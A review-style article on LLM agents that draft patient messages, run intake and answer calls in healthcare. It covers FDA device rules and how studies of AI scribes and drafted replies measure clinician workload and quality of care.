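# LLM agents for patient education, data collection and support in healthcare: effects on clinician workload and quality of care

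## Which tasks are meant, and how an LLM agent carries them out

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Hospitals and clinics now connect them to patient portals, telephone lines and the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a clinic keeps patients' records and receives their messages. Patients encounter LLMs when they ask about a prescription, describe symptoms before an appointment, want a diagnosis explained or call to change a booking. Vendors and clinics usually describe these tasks as non-diagnostic, meaning that they do not include deciding what is wrong with a patient or how to treat it. Health services adopt these tools on the claim that they reduce clinicians' work without lowering the quality of care.

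### The four uses

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 366 studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* and report that primary care physicians and nurse practitioners handle most patient messages. One of those studies, of more than 1,700 physicians, linked messages asking for medical advice to significantly more after-hours work, and specialists did more of that after-hours work than primary care physicians. Other studies in the review linked higher message volume to less capacity for new patients. Much of the work is also unpaid. US billing codes for portal messages apply only when the exchange involves a medical decision and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. An LLM can draft a reply for a clinician to edit, discard or send.

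Pre-visit intake means collecting a patient's symptoms, history and questions before the consultation. At present the patient fills in a form, a nurse or medical assistant asks some questions in the clinic, and the doctor often asks them again. This takes time from a short appointment, and someone has to type up the answers. An LLM can interview the patient at home the day before and give the doctor a summary.

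Patient education and support covers explaining a condition, a test result or a treatment, and helping the patient live with it afterwards. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists do this, often giving the same explanation several times a day. Patients then think of more questions at home and send them to the clinic as messages. *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes patient education in the routine information work that LLMs could relieve doctors of.

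Different staff handle reception and follow-up calls. Receptionists book and cancel appointments and redirect callers, and their calls are concentrated in the first hours of the day. Nurses ring patients after an operation or a hospital stay to ask about pain, wounds and medicines, and each call takes time even when nothing is wrong. An agent that answers the reception line therefore saves administrative staff time, but it reduces clinicians' workload only if fewer calls reach them.

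### From language model to agent

An LLM works by continuing text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next word fragment; the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Training on large collections of text sets those probabilities, and further training on examples of good answers gets the model to follow instructions. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this method called hallucination, in which the model generates a plausible but incorrect statement. The risk rises when the model answers without enough context. A patient's latest blood test is not in the training text, so an LLM on its own can only produce a number that looks right.

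An LLM agent is an LLM set up to carry out a task over several steps, such as holding a conversation, looking up records and passing a case to a person. The developer gives the model a list of functions it can call, such as fetching laboratory results or opening the appointment calendar. To call one, the model outputs a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or calls the function that hands the case to staff.

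Ding and colleagues report on one such agent, RadOnc-GPT, which calls functions to pull data from the EHR and writes a structured summary in 10 to 30 seconds per patient. It maintains a research registry, which is easier than dealing with patients, but the study tested both retrieval and interpretation, which matter here too. The agent retrieved demographic data with 100% accuracy and treatment plans with 99.4%. It also had to interpret the notes of 895 patients to decide whether cancer had returned or radiation had damaged bone. Its accuracy on that task was about 95 to 96% after experts had settled the disagreements, many of which turned out to be errors in the hospital's own registry.

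### One request, step by step

Maria, an invented patient aged 61, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. At nine in the evening she opens the patient portal and sees a potassium result of 5.4 mmol/L, flagged in red. She writes to ask what the number means, whether she should stop her tablets, and whether she can move Thursday's appointment.

The portal passes her text and identity to the agent, which separates her booking request, her question about the result and her question about treatment. This kind of sorting predates LLM agents. Guo and colleagues describe language classifiers that rank messages by risk and urgency, and one live deployment in which automatic routing cut response times and staff interactions.

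The agent then retrieves tonight's result and earlier ones, Maria's medication list, the plan from her last visit, the clinic's written advice on potassium and the free slots in the calendar. It can find only what somebody has entered, so if Maria recently switched to a salt substitute, which often contains potassium, the record will not show it unless she told someone.

The LLM uses this material to write an answer that explains what potassium does, states that the result is a little above the laboratory's range, adds that some blood pressure drugs can raise potassium levels, and offers Friday at 10:20.

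Before the answer reaches Maria, ordinary code can compare its figure and date with the record, search it for wording that tells a patient to start or stop a drug, and look for danger signs in her message, such as palpitations or muscle weakness. Ding and colleagues recommend separating fixed rules from generated language in this way. In one system they describe, ordinary code checks radiotherapy plans against dose limits and the LLM only reports the findings; in tests, the LLM's summaries matched the code's output every time. Such rules catch wrong numbers much better than wrong reassurances, because a phrase like "slightly high, nothing to worry about" contains no figure to compare with the record.

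The question about the tablets calls for escalation, which means that the agent hands the conversation to a person. A nurse receives Maria's message with the result, the drug list and a short summary, and Maria receives a note that a nurse will answer. The threshold for escalation largely determines whether the tool is worth having, because escalating nearly everything saves the nurse little work, while escalating too rarely means that some patients who need a clinician never reach one.

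Finally, the EHR stores Maria's message and the reply. Its audit log, which automatically records who opened or wrote what and when, shows when the nurse opened the case and the time spent on it. A clinic that wants to judge the tool later also has to keep the LLM's original answer alongside the version that was sent, because both are needed to measure how much the staff changed.

### Three arrangements for supervision

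The same software can run under different levels of supervision. Under full review, a clinician reads every output and edits, discards or sends it. Maria's explanation would wait in a nurse's inbox until morning. Under sampled review, the agent acts by itself and people check a portion of its conversations afterwards. Maria would get her explanation within a minute, and a nurse might read it the next week. With no review, the agent acts alone, and people learn of mistakes from complaints or injuries.

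Xie and colleagues argue for keeping a professional between the model and the patient, because patients often cannot tell when medical advice is wrong. In their example, a patient with abdominal pain and fever, possibly from appendicitis, delays urgent care after receiving an incomplete recommendation. A doctor would probably notice the gap. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the doctor reads attentively, while the tool is supposed to reduce the attention doctors need to give. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens full review, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved.

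If a clinic reviews a random sample of one conversation in twenty, it learns roughly how often the agent goes wrong and can correct the instructions. However, about nineteen in twenty patients who received a wrong answer will not hear from the reviewer. Sampling therefore works well for frequent, mild errors, such as a clumsy explanation or the wrong clinic address, but poorly for rare, dangerous ones.

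### Why "non-diagnostic" is a blurred label

A tool's label describes its purpose, but the text it produces sometimes goes beyond it. This is clearest in intake. A paper form has the same questions for everyone, but a conversational agent has to choose what to ask next, and a question is useful only if the answer would differ depending on the cause. For a patient with chest pain, asking whether it comes on when climbing stairs helps to separate heart disease from acid reflux, while asking about a recent long flight helps to check for a clot in the lung. To choose between these questions, the model must in effect rank the possible causes, even if it never names one. That ranking affects what the history given to the doctor includes and omits. Some tools go further and openly suggest diagnoses, as PreA, an intake agent tested in a trial, did.

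Explaining a test result has the same difficulty. An agent that tells Maria "Your potassium is 5.4 and the laboratory's upper limit is 5.1" is giving information. If it adds "This is common with your medicine", it is offering a cause, and "You can wait until Friday" is advice about care, although it looks like part of a booking. Maria will act on all three sentences, and the last determines whether she seeks help tonight. Omitting it does not solve the problem, because a calm explanation alone can also lead her to wait. Reception agents face this problem when a caller who wants an appointment next week mentions a numb arm.

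The scores of the two strongest models in a benchmark by Xie and colleagues give no reason to treat the phase before diagnosis, which includes intake, as the easy part. This partly tests a common defence of the label, that the work around diagnosis is easier and so an LLM is safer there. The benchmark has 550 questions covering 22 clinical tasks, drawn from a survey of doctors, in four phases from before diagnosis to after treatment. Xie and colleagues concluded that existing models do worse in diagnosis and treatment than in the phases on either side, but the two strongest models' scores do not fit that conclusion. GPT-4 scored 8.00 before diagnosis, 8.41 in diagnosis, 8.28 in treatment and 9.04 after treatment, and Claude 3 was also weakest before diagnosis. Newer models have long since replaced both, and a written benchmark is far from a clinic.

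### Where US device rules draw the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers who receives a program's output and what that person can do with it, rather than whether the program is "non-diagnostic". The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as appointment schedules, and decision support for clinicians. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers the administrative exclusion, among others. Its current text on decision support is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, which is non-binding guidance that sets out the agency's thinking.

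Decision support falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional without replacing their judgement. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this last criterion, because the professional has too little time for that review.

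Under FDA rules, software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment meets the definition of a device, even if its label makes only modest claims. The FDA defines a "professional" as someone with a licence, registration or certification to administer health care, which excludes most receptionists.

At a March 2026 town hall, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said that LLM software for clinicians may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables them to review the basis for its recommendations. For intake summaries and draft replies, this favours tools that show which record entries they used.

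Meeting the definition does not always bring enforcement. In the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* the agency explains that it will not expect premarket applications for low-risk software that helps patients manage a condition without specific treatment suggestions, or that automates simple tasks for health care providers. Applied to the uses described above, the FDA's texts give roughly this picture:

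| What the agent does | Who receives the output | Position under the FDA's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Moves an appointment | Patient | Not a device |
| Summarises an intake conversation | Clinician | Not a device, if all four criteria hold |
| Adds a differential diagnosis for the clinician to finalise | Clinician | The FDA does not enforce device rules, if the other criteria hold |
| Explains a condition without suggesting treatment | Patient | The FDA does not enforce device rules, if it is a device at all |
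| Tells a patient to stop or continue a drug | Patient | Device |
| Detects signs of a stroke and alerts a nurse | Clinician | Device |

On a plain reading of the last row, an agent's safety feature attracts more regulation than the conversation around it. The FDA lists detecting a life-threatening condition and raising an alarm among its examples of a device function, yet a careful clinic would want an intake or telephone agent to do this. For draft replies, the guidance has no example of a message that software writes for a patient and a clinician approves. The nearest is software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers, which the FDA treats as outside the device definition if the professional can review its basis. That comparison applies when a clinician fully reviews the reply, but not when the agent sends it itself.

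In August 2026 the FDA opened a discussion of generative AI, which includes LLMs. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the framework in the agency's discussion paper treats risk as rising when software becomes more directive or autonomous, and when the consequences of a wrong output become more serious. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of autonomy that starts with information that does not direct action, followed by information that does, then supervised action and finally fully autonomous action. On such a scale, moving a tool from full review to no review would raise its risk even if the software stayed the same.

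The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and it has changed no rule so far. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and manufacturers sent in hundreds. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The LLM tools that clinics already use for these four tasks have therefore reached patients without FDA review of their generative functions.

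## How workload and quality are measured

Without an FDA review, the evidence about these tools comes from health services, university researchers and vendors, who decide for themselves what to measure. Showing that LLM agents save work without lowering quality requires two kinds of evidence. A clinic can find out within weeks whether an agent saves its staff time, but finding out whether patients fare worse takes many more patients and usually much longer.

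Researchers have measured workload most thoroughly for a related tool, the ambient AI scribe, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and uses an LLM to draft a visit note for the doctor to correct and sign. Patients do not talk to a scribe, but a doctor checking a drafted note does much the same job as a nurse checking a drafted reply. Randomised trials of scribes therefore give a good idea of how much time such tools save and how easily a study can get that figure wrong.

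### Counting minutes

All certified EHRs have to keep an audit log, which researchers use to measure how long clinicians spend on their work. The log records only the time of each action, such as a nurse opening a result. To estimate durations, an analyst has to decide which clicks belong to which activity and how to treat the gaps between them, as Rule, Melnick and Apathy explain in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022).

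Suppose a nurse opens Maria's message and makes four more clicks, after gaps of 4, 26, 40 and 130 seconds, and the last click sends the reply. The task took 200 seconds. A program that counts only gaps shorter than 45 seconds as work records 70 seconds, and one with a five-second limit records 4. Real vendors' limits differ by about this much, though their full rules are more complex. Cerner counts events less than 45 seconds apart as active use, according to a correction (2022) to the review, while Epic uses a five-second threshold.

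The limits of event logs matter more for LLM tools than for most software because these tools can replace typing with reading. Clinicians generate a steady stream of events while typing but few while reading a draft, so logged time can fall by more than the time they actually spend.

Definitions of after-hours work also vary. Rule and colleagues found 22 studies that defined it by time of day, using seven different sets of hours. Only eight of the 102 studies in the review reported any validation of their measures. Logs record simple events accurately. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared them with direct observation of 101 visits and found close agreement on when staff logged in and out. That agreement doesn't show whether logs can measure how long someone spent reading between two clicks.

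Analysts also exclude some data. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a Dutch hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) excluded messages where clinicians took more than ten minutes to start a reply or more than six to write it, on the grounds that they had probably been interrupted. Each rule removed 4% of messages. The rules are reasonable, but they would also remove a reply that took seven minutes because the draft was wrong and the clinician had to look everything up.

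An observer with a stopwatch can see whether a doctor is reading or has left the room. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, used observers to time 535 consultations with 12 Dutch general practitioners (GPs), over two days without a scribe and two days with one. Observation is expensive, which keeps samples small, and people may work differently when watched. An observer in the consulting room also misses any work the doctor does in the evening.

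The cheapest method is to ask clinicians how long their tasks take. Their answers cover work that logs miss, such as phone calls and thinking, but the answers depend on memory and on how clinicians feel about the tool. Few researchers check one method against another. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review, found 28 studies that used logs and only two that combined methods.

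### Net time saved

Whichever clock a study uses, it may time only the part of the task that the tool speeds up. The figure a clinic needs is the net time saved per task:

Net time saved = S − (R + C + V + W)

S is the time saved on the task itself, R the time spent reviewing the tool's output, C the time spent correcting it, V each task's share of the time spent supervising the tool, and W the time spent on extra work that the tool creates. All five should include the time of everyone involved, because a tool that saves a doctor time may create extra work for a nurse.

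For example, a nurse spends 150 seconds on each of 40 messages a day. A drafting tool saves 90 seconds of typing per message, but the nurse then spends 40 seconds checking the draft against the record and 15 correcting it. Supervising the tool, which includes updating its instructions and sampling its output, takes an average of 5 seconds per message, and answering follow-up questions from patients confused by a reply takes another 10. The net saving is 20 seconds per message, or about 13 minutes a day.

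That total holds only if the number of messages stays the same. If it rises, the daily saving is the old number of messages times the old time per message, minus the new number times the new time. Each message now takes 130 seconds, so 46 messages take almost exactly as long as 40 did before. Quick, friendly replies might well encourage patients to write 15% more often, and the nurse would then save almost no time overall, even though each message takes less time.

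Scribe studies show that the time saved on documentation can exceed the net time saved. In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation time fell from 329 to 100 seconds. But work after the conversation rose from 155 to 209 seconds because clinicians had to review and edit the note, and the total length of the encounter did not change significantly. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a time-and-motion study at Singapore General Hospital, found that documentation took 0.8 minutes less and consultations stayed the same length.

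The Dutch observers recorded 42.7 seconds less documentation time per consultation. A few of the GPs said they now spent some of that time waiting while patients undressed for an examination, instead of typing as they used to.

Estimating the time saved per shift from the time saved per encounter also requires an accurate figure for how often staff use the tool. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 72.6 seconds per encounter at Stanford. A doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save about 24 minutes. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), doctors used scribes in about a third of visits. At that rate, the Stanford saving would be about eight minutes a shift.

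### Ratings of effort and burnout

Tasks that take the same amount of time can differ in how demanding they are. An hour of typing notes from memory, for example, may be harder than an hour of correcting them. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is designed to measure this difference. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The overall score is an average of these ratings, which some researchers weight by how much each scale matters for the task.

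Health researchers often use only part of a workload questionnaire. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, asked 79 clinicians in Hawaii three questions about writing notes, scored from 0 to 20, before and after a three-month pilot. Mental demand fell from 12.3 to 6.6, time pressure from 14.6 to 6.1 and effort from 14.1 to 7.9. These drops are large, but the clinicians had volunteered, they knew they were using the new tool, and there was no comparison group. The questions covered only note-writing, so the scores would have fallen even if the saved effort had moved to another part of the day.

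Some of the workload might have moved to checking the machine's output. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 professionals and found that none had measured the burden of checking with a validated instrument. In their pooled results, AI scribes reduced mental workload and burnout, but each estimate rests on only two or three studies and on early adopters who chose the tool. The pooled odds ratio for burnout was 0.47, so the odds roughly halved. A new hospital's own odds ratio would probably fall between 0.06 and 3.82, a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

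Burnout scales measure exhaustion, detachment from work and similar symptoms over recent weeks. Health services care about burnout because burnt-out clinicians tend to leave. But staffing, pay and a difficult winter also affect scores, and a change in paperwork is only a small influence. Many studies also reduce the score to a yes-or-no figure. In the Hawaii study, a score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as burnout, so a drop from 3 to 2 counted as an improvement but a drop from 5 to 3 did not. The number of clinicians with burnout fell from 47 to 40 of 79, which was not statistically significant.

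Before-and-after surveys with no control group tend to show larger effects than controlled studies. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Novelty could explain some of the drop over such a short period.

### Logged time against felt time

A randomised trial deals with some of these problems because seasonal changes affect the control group too. The largest so far, UCLA's *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to work as usual from November 2024 to early January 2025. The main outcome was logged time spent writing notes.

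According to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*, physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, while those without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds. Without the control group, a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the tool's saving by nearly a factor of two.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) included 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but the starting date is random, and those still waiting act as the control group. The clinicians started in three waves, and the main outcomes were professional fulfilment and burnout rather than time.

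The table shows the trials' logged results alongside what clinicians reported. It also includes two non-randomised studies that measured both in the same group of people.

| Study | Logged time | What clinicians reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla group | Note-writing time 9.5% lower than control | Task load 31.7 points lower on a scale of 0 to 400 (borderline) |
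| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX group | 1.7% lower, not significant | Task load 39.9 points lower |
| Afshar and Baumann | Notes about 20 minutes less per 8-hour day; after-hours work about 11 minutes less, not significant (both without outliers) | Share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% |
| Harvey and colleagues | After-hours work 3.6 minutes a day less among frequent users, not significant | Clinicians reporting 8 or more after-hours hours a week fell from 25 to 6 of 79 |
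| *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) | Note time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour | 86.5% felt they saved time |

In the UCLA trial, the physicians with DAX saved no measurable time but reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla. Their improvement in task load was equivalent to about 10 points out of 100 on each of four questions. Low use partly explains the weak time results, since a tool that doctors use in one visit out of three cannot save much time on the average note.

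The Wisconsin result depends on how the analysts treated extreme values. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a headline reduction of 30 minutes in after-hours work. Afshar and Baumann traced some of the extreme values to scaling everyone's time to an eight-hour day, which can inflate after-hours work for clinicians with short clinics. Someone with one scheduled hour and half an hour of evening work appears to work four hours in the evening. Once they excluded the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer significant. The saving in note time held up in a similar check.

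*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* matched survey answers from physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, to their audit logs and found no overall association between the two. Physicians whose logged time had not changed still had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe had "significantly" reduced it, compared with only 43% for those who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

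One explanation is that clinicians mistake relief for saved time, because they no longer have to remember the whole visit until they can write it down. If so, the relief is a real benefit and a good reason to buy a scribe, but not to schedule more patients. The time savings may not exist, and the San Francisco researchers warn that asking physicians to see more patients could cancel out the gain in well-being. A less generous explanation is that people who chose a tool want it to work. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), a smaller randomised trial with 45 clinicians, also enrolled only volunteers. Doctors know whether software is writing their notes, so randomisation does not remove this bias from survey answers, though it protects logged time from the bias much better.

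*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, has the largest dataset and reports similar, modest figures. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, of whom 1,809 adopted an AI scribe, and compared the change among adopters with the change among colleagues without one over the same months. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 minutes less on documentation but only 13.4 minutes less in the EHR overall. The difference presumably went to other work in the EHR, such as reading old notes or answering messages. After-hours work did not fall significantly. Rebecca Mishuris, an author of the study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that these savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

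Rotenstein and colleagues also measured throughput, the number of patients or tasks handled in a given period. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%, which brought in slightly more revenue. Throughput is easy to count, but it doesn't distinguish capacity from workload. An extra visit could mean that the doctor had time for it or worked harder. Message counts are even more ambiguous, because a tool that confuses patients generates more messages, and a clinic that answers all of them has a higher throughput.

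### Measures of quality

Satisfaction scores are the most common measure of what patients think. They detect rudeness and long waits well but wrong information poorly, because most patients cannot recognize it. Scores also tend to start near the maximum, which leaves little room to show a benefit. Among patients of the most frequent scribe users in Hawaii, the share who agreed "definitely" that the clinician listened carefully was 92.6% before the pilot and 93.2% during it.

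Experts can judge whether an answer is correct, complete and clear, but only from the information they are given. A reviewer who sees only a drafted reply can check its medical statements but cannot know that it ignores a drug on the patient's list. Averages also hide the most important cases. Afshar and Baumann report an average accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5 for 7,966 notes, but a service could reach that average with mostly excellent notes and a few dangerous ones. Having experts rate thousands of notes is too expensive, so the Wisconsin team's toolkit uses an LLM as the judge. However, an LLM judge may miss the same kinds of errors as the LLM that wrote the notes.

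Counting errors avoids the problem with averages, but it requires someone to look for them. Harvey and colleagues collected clinicians' ratings for 494 of more than 25,600 notes, and clinicians rated 12 of those drafts (2.4%) "not at all" accurate. The true rate would be lower if clinicians mostly rated notes that annoyed them, and higher if busy clinicians signed bad notes without reading or rating them. Omissions are even harder to count because reading the finished note doesn't reveal a missing symptom. Van Linschoten and colleagues compared the contents of notes and found that those written with the scribe had about 20% fewer symptoms and 18% more items about the plan.

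Patient outcomes, such as emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths, are the most direct measures of quality of care, but they are rare, appear slowly and have many causes. A misleading explanation of a potassium result would harm only a few of the patients who read it, and those patients might go to a different hospital. Studies of non-diagnostic tools therefore seldom follow patients for long enough to detect these outcomes, and many do not report harms.

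### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

A study that finds no significant difference in quality may have been too small to detect one, though health services often take the result as proof that the tool is safe. Suppose a hospital tests an agent for follow-up calls with 400 patients, half of whom get a nurse's call and half the agent's. In the nurse's group, 180 of 200 patients (90%) can then correctly explain how to take their medicines, against 176 of 200 (88%) in the agent's group. The difference of 2 percentage points is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 8 points worse to 4 points better. The hospital therefore cannot rule out that, for every 100 patients called, the agent leaves about 8 more than a nurse would unable to explain how to take their medicines.

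In a non-inferiority test, researchers set a margin before the study, the largest loss they would accept in return for the time saved. If the margin is 5 points, they conclude that the agent is "no worse" only if the confidence interval excludes losses of 5 points or more. With 200 patients per group, the interval includes such losses, so the agent fails the test even though the difference is not significant.

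If the hospital repeated the study with 2,000 patients per group and got the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 3.9 and 0.1 points worse. The agent would then pass the non-inferiority test, but it would also be statistically significantly worse than the nurse. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether 5 points was a sensible margin, which is a judgement about patients that can't be settled by statistics. A margin that suits medication explanations would be far too wide for recognising a stroke.

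The abstract of the Dutch GP study, by contrast, describes total consultation time as unchanged, but the estimate was a saving of 61 seconds, with an interval from 132 seconds shorter to 1 second longer. Both a one-minute saving and no saving are plausible on those figures. Patient experience also did not differ significantly on any of five scales, but the study had not defined how large a difference would count as worse.

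Safety claims often rest on a sample of conversations in which nothing went wrong, but such a sample only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a dangerous error happens with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is known as the rule of three. A clinic that reviews 300 conversations and finds no dangerous error can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. If the agent handles 50,000 conversations a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 dangerous errors. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the clinic would have to review 30,000 conversations without finding a dangerous error.

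In the UCLA trial, physicians used the two scribes in roughly 15,250 visits and reported one adverse event, which was mild. Under the rule, no serious events in 15,250 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 5,000, assuming that physicians noticed and reported every serious event. If they reported only half, the limit doubles. The same physicians indicated on a questionnaire that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

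### Testing a model and testing a service

All of these measures can also go wrong when researchers apply them to the LLM alone instead of to the people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial to measure the difference, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to act as the patient. One group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search, and the other three groups each got a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+).

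When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because users often left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. About a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, and users were not much good at picking out the right ones. Two people described nearly the same signs of a brain haemorrhage, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie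 down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. The models' scores on exam-style questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how people fared in conversation. The researchers then replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients, a method developers like because it is fast and puts no one at risk. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, varied less, and predicted the human results only weakly.

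There are reasons not to read too much into the exact numbers. The participants were acting and had no pain or fear to describe. Their task was diagnostic, and explaining a known condition is easier. All three models are also old by now, and a newer model that asks better questions might get much of the information that users leave out. The trial is therefore worth repeating with newer models, rather than inferring the results from their exam scores, since that inference failed here.

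The JAMA systematic review by Bedi and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of evaluations of LLMs in health care used data from real patient care. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite this figure as a reason for testing draft replies in a working hospital. Newer studies have improved the evidence mainly for AI scribes, and mainly on workload. Even for scribes, Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for reduced mental workload and low for reduced burnout. Their search, which ran to January 2026 and covered all types of clinical AI, found only 21 studies with a validated measure of mental workload or burnout.

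## Drafting replies to patients' messages

Scribe trials show that clinicians can feel relief without saving much logged time, and the same may be true of drafted replies to patients' messages. Doctors choose when to use a scribe, but drafting software writes a reply to most incoming messages, and clinicians have to deal with each draft whether or not it helps.

Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of LLM-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. Most tested models on simulated or de-identified messages. The live pilots took place mainly in the inbox of the EHR made by Epic, a US company that supplies many large hospitals. Epic announced its first pilot in April 2023. Many health systems have since rolled out the drafting tool broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

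### From a message to a draft

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe how their Dutch hospital drafts replies. When a patient's message arrives, a small, cheap model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. The software adds the patient's message and selected facts from the record, such as age, allergies, current medicines and future appointments. A larger model, GPT-4, then writes the draft. The hospital set the model's "temperature" to 0, which makes it always pick the most probable next word fragment, so the same message produces more or less the same draft.

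On a typical day at the University of California, San Diego, the draft appeared about 55 seconds after the message. If the software took longer than four minutes, the physician saw the message without a draft.

The clinician opens the message, sees the draft next to it and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". Either way, the clinician has to edit or approve the text before sending it, although clinicians sometimes miss errors at this step. San Diego also added a line to the reply saying that software had generated part of it. This disclosure can slightly lower patients' satisfaction.

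A draft can be only as specific as the facts the software passes to the model. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University in which the model always received the patient's preferred name and pharmacy. For general questions it also received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, and for clerical requests it received the medication list and recent test results. The hospital restricted the data because of privacy, cost and limits on the model's response time. Maria's message about her potassium, her tablets and Thursday's appointment fits several categories. If the filter had labelled it "general", the model would have written about her potassium without access to the result or her medication list.

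Writing the prompts also takes staff time. The Dutch team tested each version on at least 20 old messages per category and needed three to six rounds. They also fixed translation mistakes, such as a Dutch phrase for "hearing loss" that came out as "no ears". Six physicians then tried the tool for three months in a dummy version of the EHR. Audit logs of replies to patients do not include this work, which should be counted as supervision when calculating net time saved.

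### The 2023 pilots

Stanford ran a five-week pilot of AI-drafted replies in July and August 2023 with 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. On average, clinicians started from the draft in 20% of the replies for which they had one. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report that the time spent reading and writing did not change, while ratings of task load and exhaustion fell significantly. Task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, a large drop given how seldom clinicians used the drafts. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no control group.

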